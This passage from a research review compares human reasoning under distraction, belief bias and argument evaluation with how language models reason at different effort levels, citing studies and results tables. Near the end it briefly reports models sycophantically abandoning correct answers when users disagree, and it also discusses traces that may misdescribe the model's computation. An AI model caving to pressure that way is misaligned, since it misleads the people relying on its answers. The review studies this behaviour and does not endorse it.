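| Distracted and more agreeable | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |

Acceptance of weak arguments rises by 12 points in both distracted groups, so researchers couldn't distinguish the groups by testing only weak arguments. Several experiments on language models have this limitation because they offer the model only wrong suggestions.

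A warning to be sceptical could correct the group that agrees too readily, but the group that is worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones already rejects too many strong ones. Petty and colleagues' result resembles the middle row, so distraction makes people more likely to reject good arguments as well as to accept bad ones.

Later work on persuasion suggests that distracted people base their attitudes more on the feelings they have while taking in a message. When distracted participants had more time to think about what the message implied, they relied less on those feelings, and distraction no longer changed how much the strength of the arguments affected their attitudes.

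### Belief as the default

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the idea that people believe whatever they understand and need further effort to stop believing it. They took this idea from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza and contrasted it with René Descartes's view that people can understand a claim before deciding whether to believe it.

Gilbert and colleagues compare Spinoza's version of the mind to a library that tags fiction and leaves nonfiction untagged. A new novel looks like nonfiction until a librarian has read and tagged it. In Descartes's library, every book gets a fiction or nonfiction tag, so an untagged book is clearly unassessed. Both systems sort the books correctly if the librarians have time to finish, but if something interrupts them, only Spinoza's system leaves some fiction looking like nonfiction.

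In one experiment, 35 students read sentences that supposedly taught them words of the Hopi language, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were made up, so students couldn't use prior knowledge to judge the sentences. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded less than a second later, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. A second experiment replaced the sentences with videos of smiling men, whose happiness the experimenters labelled as true or false. The tables of results look much alike:

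| Correctly identified later | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |
| Truly happy faces | 60% | 65% |
| Falsely happy faces | 65% | 35% |

Interruption made students worse at remembering which sentences were false but not which were true, as Spinoza's view predicts. When students misidentified sentences they had never seen, they called them false more often than true, so they weren't just guessing "true" when they had forgotten a sentence.

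The evidence that students believed the false sentences is weaker than the 20-point fall suggests, because they could also answer that they had received no information about a sentence or had never seen it. The share of false sentences they called true rose by only 12 points, from 21% to 33%, so part of the fall came from students forgetting the label rather than believing the sentence. The 12-point rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067), and each student saw only two interrupted false sentences.

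In the experiment with faces, showing students the label before the face rather than after it made no difference. Gilbert and colleagues take this as a sign that people can't adopt a sceptical attitude in advance. But only 18 students provided usable data, and each saw just one interrupted face per combination of label and order, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of forewarning.

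A third experiment had no interruption. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then either judged further statements about it or just read them quickly. Reading a false statement without judging it made students more likely to call it true a few moments later.

False statements can also affect decisions. In Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), *You can't not believe everything you read*, people judged a criminal defendant after seeing false information about the case. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), participants acted as judges and read robbery reports with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and less serious in another. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers that scrolled past.

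The essay collection Read the Sequences reports the prison sentences that participants recommended for a robber after reading false statements about the crime. Undistracted participants recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted participants recommended 5.83 years when the statements excused the crime and nearly twice as much when they made it worse. All participants knew that the statements printed in red were false, so knowing that a claim is false may not be enough to keep it from influencing a decision. In another experiment in the series, participants under time pressure judged how likeable a college student was, and they also believed the false information.

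Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argued that the effect depends on what people learn when they find out that a statement is false. If a tica is not a fox, it could be anything else, so people can remember this only by remembering "fox" and that it's wrong. But someone who doesn't own a television is unusual and perhaps bookish, and people can remember that description without storing the original claim.

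In one experiment, 20 students saw faces with statements such as "this person owns a television", labelled true or false, and a tone sometimes interrupted them. The interruptions made students mistake false statements for true ones only when learning that a statement was false gave little information about the person, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast".

They then tested whether people believe a claim while its truth is still unknown. Sixteen students read statements about people, for example that someone expects things to turn out for the best. After each statement, they decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. The students were faster when they had learned that the statement was true than when they had learned it was false or learned nothing about its truth. If people believed every claim by default, an unlabelled statement should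 have sped them up as much as a true one.

Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann add that most of the evidence for Spinoza's view comes from experiments that used made-up facts. Nobody knows anything about glarks, for example, that could contradict a false claim about them. Someone reading an argument on a familiar subject, however, may notice a false premise right away.

In most of the experiments by Gilbert and by Hasson, the experimenters told participants which statements were false, so participants only had to remember the corrections. In the glark experiment, participants had to judge the statements themselves, but could compare each one with facts they had just learned. Both tasks are probably easier than finding an error in an argument. Hasson and colleagues' result suggests that distracted people are more likely to retain a correction if it also tells them what is true. A reader who learns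 only that one premise of the golden-sheep argument is wrong might soon fall back on the argument, whereas learning that the host could have revealed the prize would give them an alternative to remember.

### Right answers without deliberation

Bago and De Neys point out that people who answered Evans and Curtis-Holmes's syllogisms correctly might have reasoned logically from the start. So even if hurried people make more mistakes, unhurried people don't necessarily begin with the wrong answer and then correct it.

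To find out what comes first, they asked for two answers to each problem. People gave the first one immediately, then had as long as they liked to give a final one. Four experiments made it increasingly hard to deliberate before the first answer:

- In one, 101 people recruited online were simply told to answer with their first intuition.
- Another set a strict deadline for the first answer.
- A third occupied people's working memory with a second task.
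- The last combined the deadline with the second task.

The problems were syllogisms and questions about probability. One question in this style describes an event attended by 995 computer technicians and 5 boxers, and asks whether someone described as "strong" is more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but there are 199 technicians for every boxer. Even if every boxer is strong, a technician is the better guess as long as more than one technician in 199 is strong.

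Bago and De Neys found that people who ended with the correct answer to such a problem had often given it as their first response, whereas the standard dual-process account predicts that a correct final answer should usually follow an incorrect first one. People gave these correct first answers quickly and with high confidence, and the results hardly changed across the four experiments. If these answers had depended on quick deliberation, a deadline combined with a second task should have made them much rarer.

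Other experiments suggest that people can process logic quickly. Handley and colleagues asked participants to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. Participants took longer and made more errors when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity, although the task gave them no reason to consider validity. Thompson (2018) argues that such findings undermine the assumption that belief-based answers are necessarily fast and logic-based answers necessarily slow.

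Bago and De Neys propose that several intuitions compete, some logical and some based on belief or stereotype, and that their relative strength determines the answer. On this account, a deadline reduces accuracy most when the misleading intuition is stronger than the logical one. This could explain why time pressure increases errors in some experiments and not in others. It also implies that practised reasoners can answer faster with little loss of accuracy, at least on familiar kinds of problems.

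Deliberation may still improve on intuition. Newman, Gibb and Thompson found that people under a deadline were slightly more likely to accept valid inferences than invalid ones, and that the difference grew when they had time to reflect. But Thompson and colleagues had earlier found that people spent little time reconsidering and hardly ever changed their first answer. Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they use it, and the same is true of raising a model's token limit.

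### Who checks whose reasons

People who reconsider an answer may look only for reasons to keep it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think someone else wrote it.

In their first experiment, 237 people recruited online answered five syllogisms, each with an unstated premise, and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again, along with their own answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers had switched the two, presenting the person's real answer and argument as the other participant's and attributing to the person an answer they hadn't given.

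About half of the participants later said they had noticed a switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones.

The second experiment, with 174 people, added a quick answer before the explanation. This makes it possible to compare how people treated an answer while they were defending it with how they treated it when it seemed to belong to someone else. These are the results for people who didn't notice the switch, on the switched problem:

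| What people were doing | Valid answers kept or accepted | Invalid answers kept or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their own quick answer | 76% | 80% |
| Judging their own argument as another person's | 57% | 31% |

While people explained their own answers, they kept wrong ones as readily as right ones (d′ of about zero). When they judged arguments they thought were someone else's, they became stricter and better at telling right from wrong (d′ of about 0.7). Seeing the problem again can't easily explain the improvement, because people also saw it again when they explained their quick answer, and the share with a valid answer then fell from 53% to 43%. It rose to 64% after they judged the argument they thought was someone else's.

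The result may not apply to the best reasoners, because the main analysis excludes everyone who noticed the switch. Of the people who had answered correctly, 61% noticed it, compared with 30% of those who had answered incorrectly. Discover magazine suggests that some of the remaining participants may have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers.

The comparison also changed more than who had supposedly written the argument. When someone's original answer was invalid, the researchers attributed the valid answer to them. Some people may have recognised the better answer when they saw the two together, without finding the flaw in their old argument. Others may have kept the attributed answer just because they thought it was theirs. This second possibility would explain some of the strictness, but not why people rejected more arguments for invalid answers than for valid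 ones.

Trouche and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. A speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects, so the speaker has little need to check it closely first. The listener has to be more careful, to avoid accepting something false.

Disagreement seems to affect how people evaluate arguments more than distrust does. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that when people received equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, the source didn't seem to affect their evaluations. They expect respect for a speaker to influence how much effort people put into understanding the speaker's reasons, but not how people judge those reasons at a given level of effort.

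A second person who has reached a different answer may be more useful for catching bad reasons than extra time for the person who wrote them. Someone who already agrees with the conclusion would help much less, because belief bias makes people lenient towards arguments for what they believe. A person working alone may get part of the benefit by arguing the other side. *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (2022), a study of how people recognise fallacies, cites earlier research in which people were better at seeing that a fallacy was a problem when told to consider the opposite perspective.

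## Direct comparisons of model reasoning with human deliberation

Several studies give models problems that psychologists designed for people, and vary whether or how much the models reason. Most of these problems contain an irrelevant number or a familiar association instead of a written argument. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether a reasoning trace works like human deliberation than about how models handle wrong justifications.

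### Decision biases

If a trace works like deliberation, dual-process accounts suggest that decision biases should shrink as the trace gets longer. Kraishan tested this with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions meant to differ only in a detail irrelevant to the choice. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

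The models chose from a numbered scale of options. The bias score is the shift that the detail causes, as a share of the scale:

s = k × (average choice with the detail − average choice without it) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction expected of people with the bias. Kraishan did not test people and took these directions from the benchmark that supplied the vignettes.

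| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | drift towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | overrate what comes to mind easily | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | persist with a failing decision | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | favour evidence for what they believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
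| Framing | choose differently when gains become losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | weigh losses more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Its score corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. Only anchoring and the reversed framing effect were statistically reliable after correction for testing six biases.

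To see whether reasoning helped, Kraishan compared the size of the shifts, regardless of direction, in reasoning models and matched models without reasoning. The shifts were 0.031 larger in the reasoning models (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). The matched models' average shift was roughly 0.25, so even the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only about 4%. This is fairly firm evidence that reasoning did little to protect these models on these vignettes.

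Loss aversion complicates the comparison. Kraishan suggests that a model would produce the reversed score if it chose the option with the higher expected value. But such a model should score zero if the two versions were equivalent, so some of the shift may be sound calculation that is being counted as bias.

The evidence on the amount of reasoning is weaker because the token ranges in Kraishan's log are narrow. No model's shifts reliably shrank as it used more tokens, and GPT-5.1's grew slightly. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the best test because it had the widest range of those starting from no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 always used at least about 500 reasoning tokens, so their results can't show the effect of the first few hundred. With only five vignettes per bias, the experiment could also have missed a reduction in any one bias.

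Telling models to restate every number before answering may have reduced anchoring more than extra reasoning did. With this instruction, anchoring fell on all five anchoring vignettes (p = 0.057), but the average fall was 0.015, so about nine-tenths of the anchoring remained. An anchor also comes with no reasons, so it is more like a bare hint than a justification with a false step.

If reducing reasoning effort doesn't change how often models accept incorrect justifications, that doesn't necessarily mean they differ from people. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes that Evans and Stanovich themselves call it a fallacy to equate Type 2 thinking with correct answers. It also summarises Mercier and Sperber's view that solitary deliberation entrenches an opinion more often than it corrects one. A reasoning trace is solitary in this sense, so if they are right, a longer trace should help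 little.

### Trace length and human response times

People take longer to solve harder problems, and reasoning models write longer reasoning traces for them. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces predicted how long people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.57 among problems of the same type and 0.97 between types.

Hu and Wang tested whether effort affects how closely the number of reasoning tokens a model uses correlates with people's response times. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes, and used existing data for the human response times. Between tasks, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but the average was almost identical at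 every level.

The match extended to small differences in difficulty. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on the harder kind of arithmetic problem, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Carrying a digit slowed people on sums written in numerals but had no reliable effect on sums written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern. Hu and Wang compare the models to a skilled person, whose habits come from practice and change little with extra time.

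Their result is weak evidence about what a real cut in effort would do, because the effort setting barely changed the length of many traces. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference to the match between models and humans as if it made one.

If low effort halved the length of every reasoning trace, the correlation would stay the same, because hard problems would still take proportionally more tokens than easy ones. The model could therefore lose many of its checks without any change in this measure.

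### Plausible and implausible sentences

A problem's content can affect how well people reason about its structure. Psychologists call this a content effect, and belief bias is an example. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reported similar effects in models that predate today's reasoning models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduces the effect when models solve syllogisms.

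Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, looked for the same weakness in reading by writing sentences with up to six nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" is plausible. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same grammar but is implausible. The waiter delivers the mail, but a reader who relies on familiar associations might say that the mailman does.

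They asked 9,720 questions about 360 sentences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for a thinking version of DeepSeek-V3. These are Claude's scores on the most deeply nested sentences:

| Questions | Plausible, thinking off | Implausible, thinking off | Plausible, thinking on | Implausible, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: who did what | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
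| Medium: counting and nested links | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Hard: chains of events | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Across the three kinds of question, thinking narrowed the average gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 12.9 points to 4.6. Almost all of this narrowing came from the easy questions. On the medium ones, thinking helped more with plausible sentences and opened a gap of 13 points. For Gemini and DeepSeek, thinking helped more with plausible sentences overall, so it didn't make these models less dependent on plausibility.

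The traces show some of the ways this can happen. In one, Gemini chose a verb because it suited a bicycle, although the grammar required a different one. In another, it refused to say who had read the mailman his rights, because the answer, a teacher, made no sense. Thinking could also hurt on simple material, lowering Claude's score on medium questions about the least nested implausible sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%. In some traces, the model counted the characters correctly but later abandoned that count.

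Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a pilot with 24 people, on sentences with up to four nested clauses. Plausibility helped people at some depths and hurt them at others, whereas the models' advantage on plausible sentences grew steadily with depth when thinking was off. But each human score comes from three people answering six questions about one sentence. Accuracy on plausible sentences fell to 39% at the third depth and rose to 72% at the fourth, which probably reflects the particular sentences and readers more than a difference in how people process language. The pilot also didn't put anyone under time pressure, so it can't show how deliberation affects people's answers.

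Extra reasoning can move models and people in opposite directions. "Some boys play" usually suggests that not all of them do, although it is literally true if they all play. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that thinking made 30 of 40 public models and GPT-5 read "some" or "or" more literally. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces and forced an answer, the share of "not all" readings rose from 35.8% with no trace to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. People, by contrast, tend to read "some" more literally when they are hurried or distracted, although psychologists dispute why. DeepSeek-V4 moved the other way from most models, and the direction for Claude models depended on the answer format. Neither reading is a mistake, so these shifts don't show that reasoning made the models better or worse at judging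 arguments.

### Truth bias

People tend to assume that others are telling the truth. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* tested models for this truth bias with 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half written to deceive. An unbiased judge would rate 50% of the reviews truthful. Averaged over three prompts, three reasoning models rated 59.3% truthful, compared with 71.0% for three other models from the same developers.

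Contrary to this average, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.7%, well above the 55.3% of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the gap as inconsistent across models.

The published figures for the most neutral prompt show how much of the difference lies in discrimination (d′) and how much in leniency (c):

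| Model | Honest reviews judged truthful | Deceptive reviews judged truthful | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 90% | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 75% | 41% | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86% | 47% | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 56% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 90% | 0.4 | −1.5 |

Overall accuracy was 54.5% for GPT-4.1 and 67.0% for o3, but the gain seems to come from o3 being less lenient, since discrimination (d′) is about the same for both. In every pair, leniency differs more than discrimination does. With 100 reviews of each kind, the small differences in d′ could easily be due to chance.

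Changing the prompt could also make a model less lenient without making it more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 79.5% of the reviews truthful under the neutral prompt and 55.5% when told that half were deceptive, while its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.5%.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* compares models with people using human results from earlier research. Its finding that reasoning models are more biased can't hold for all of them, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 44.8% over the three prompts, a slight bias towards calling reviews deceptive. The task also differs from judging an argument, since a review can be deceptive without containing a bad inference. More reasoning may help little if the text offers few reliable clues.

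### What a budget limits

A small token budget limits how much a model can work out from the premises it is given. The model can still access the whole prompt as it produces each token, unlike a distracted person, who may lose track of a premise.

For models, distraction is therefore separate from low effort, and an experimenter can vary the two independently. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, did this with more than 20 models, and compared them with 48 students from an earlier experiment. The problems described two independent causes of one effect. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This is called explaining away, and its size is:

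chance of rain if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off − chance of rain if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on

The students showed a difference of only about 0.1, while most models showed a much larger one. Irrelevant text in the prompt reduced explaining away in many models, and asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. Reasoning can therefore counteract distraction in a model, whereas a distracting task reduces a person's ability to reason.

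Dettki and colleagues also found that people allowed more for unmentioned causes, while most models treated the stated causes as almost the only ones. The problems gave no base rates, so neither approach is clearly right. But a reader who takes the stated facts as complete may be less likely to notice a missing premise, such as the one in the golden-sheep argument, though the experiment didn't test this. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on how much models allowed for unmentioned causes.

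### Whether the trace is the reasoning

When people explain how they solved a problem, their explanation may not match how they actually thought. A model's reasoning trace may also misdescribe the computation behind it, but the trace can influence the answer because the model generates each new token from the text so far. Experiments that insert errors into the trace show that changing it can change the answer.

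This distinction is part of a dispute, summarised by Hu and Wang, over the match between trace length and human response times. Vankov and colleagues pointed to long traces for trivial questions such as "2 + 2" and argued that models may have learned a wordy style. Hu separately argued that a trace can help the model produce later text without faithfully representing how it reaches the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces can track the effort of human thinking without being faithful. Hu and Wang compare such traces to people's spoken accounts of their own thinking.

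Both sides can be right, because a trace could be longer on the problems that people find hard and still give reasons that played no part in the answer. Learning to imitate traces also doesn't fully preserve the match in length. In earlier work by Hu and colleagues, the trace lengths of models that learned to reason by copying another model's traces had an average correlation of 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied.

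A deadline for a person and a token limit for a model may remove different things when each is judging a wrong justification. A deadline cuts short the person's thinking, including any not put into words, whereas a token limit removes written steps. The model still does some computation for each token it writes, including the first word of its answer.

### Other people's arguments and one's own

People in Trouche and colleagues' experiment judged an argument more strictly, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, when they thought it was someone else's. Models may have a similar gap, since two of those that Arcuschin and colleagues tested could recognise their own illogical shortcuts afterwards. But the researchers had asked them to look for such steps, and nobody had asked this when the models wrote the solutions. That request may explain why the models recognised the shortcuts,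 regardless of who had written the argument.

Supposed authorship can also affect models less than it affects people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models, including GPT-5.2, rated the logic of the same comments on news headlines, some of which were labeled as written by a human or an AI. The labels biased people's ratings more than the models'. However, none of the labels identified a comment as the reader's own, which was the crucial part of Trouche's experiment.

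In conversation, models often give up correct answers when someone disagrees, whereas people can defend their own answers too stubbornly. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports that giving in under pressure lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and that reasoning models shifted about as much as their counterparts without reasoning. If a model gives in because it defers to the other speaker, extra reasoning won't necessarily make it judge that speaker's argument more strictly.

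A closer equivalent of Trouche's experiment would show a model correct and incorrect arguments it had written, presenting each either as its own earlier reply or as a stranger's. The model would judge the arguments at several levels of reasoning effort, with the question kept the same under both attributions. If d′ were higher for arguments attributed to a stranger at every level, that attribution would help the model even at low effort. If d′ were higher only at high effort, the model would need more reasoning to benefit from the attribution.
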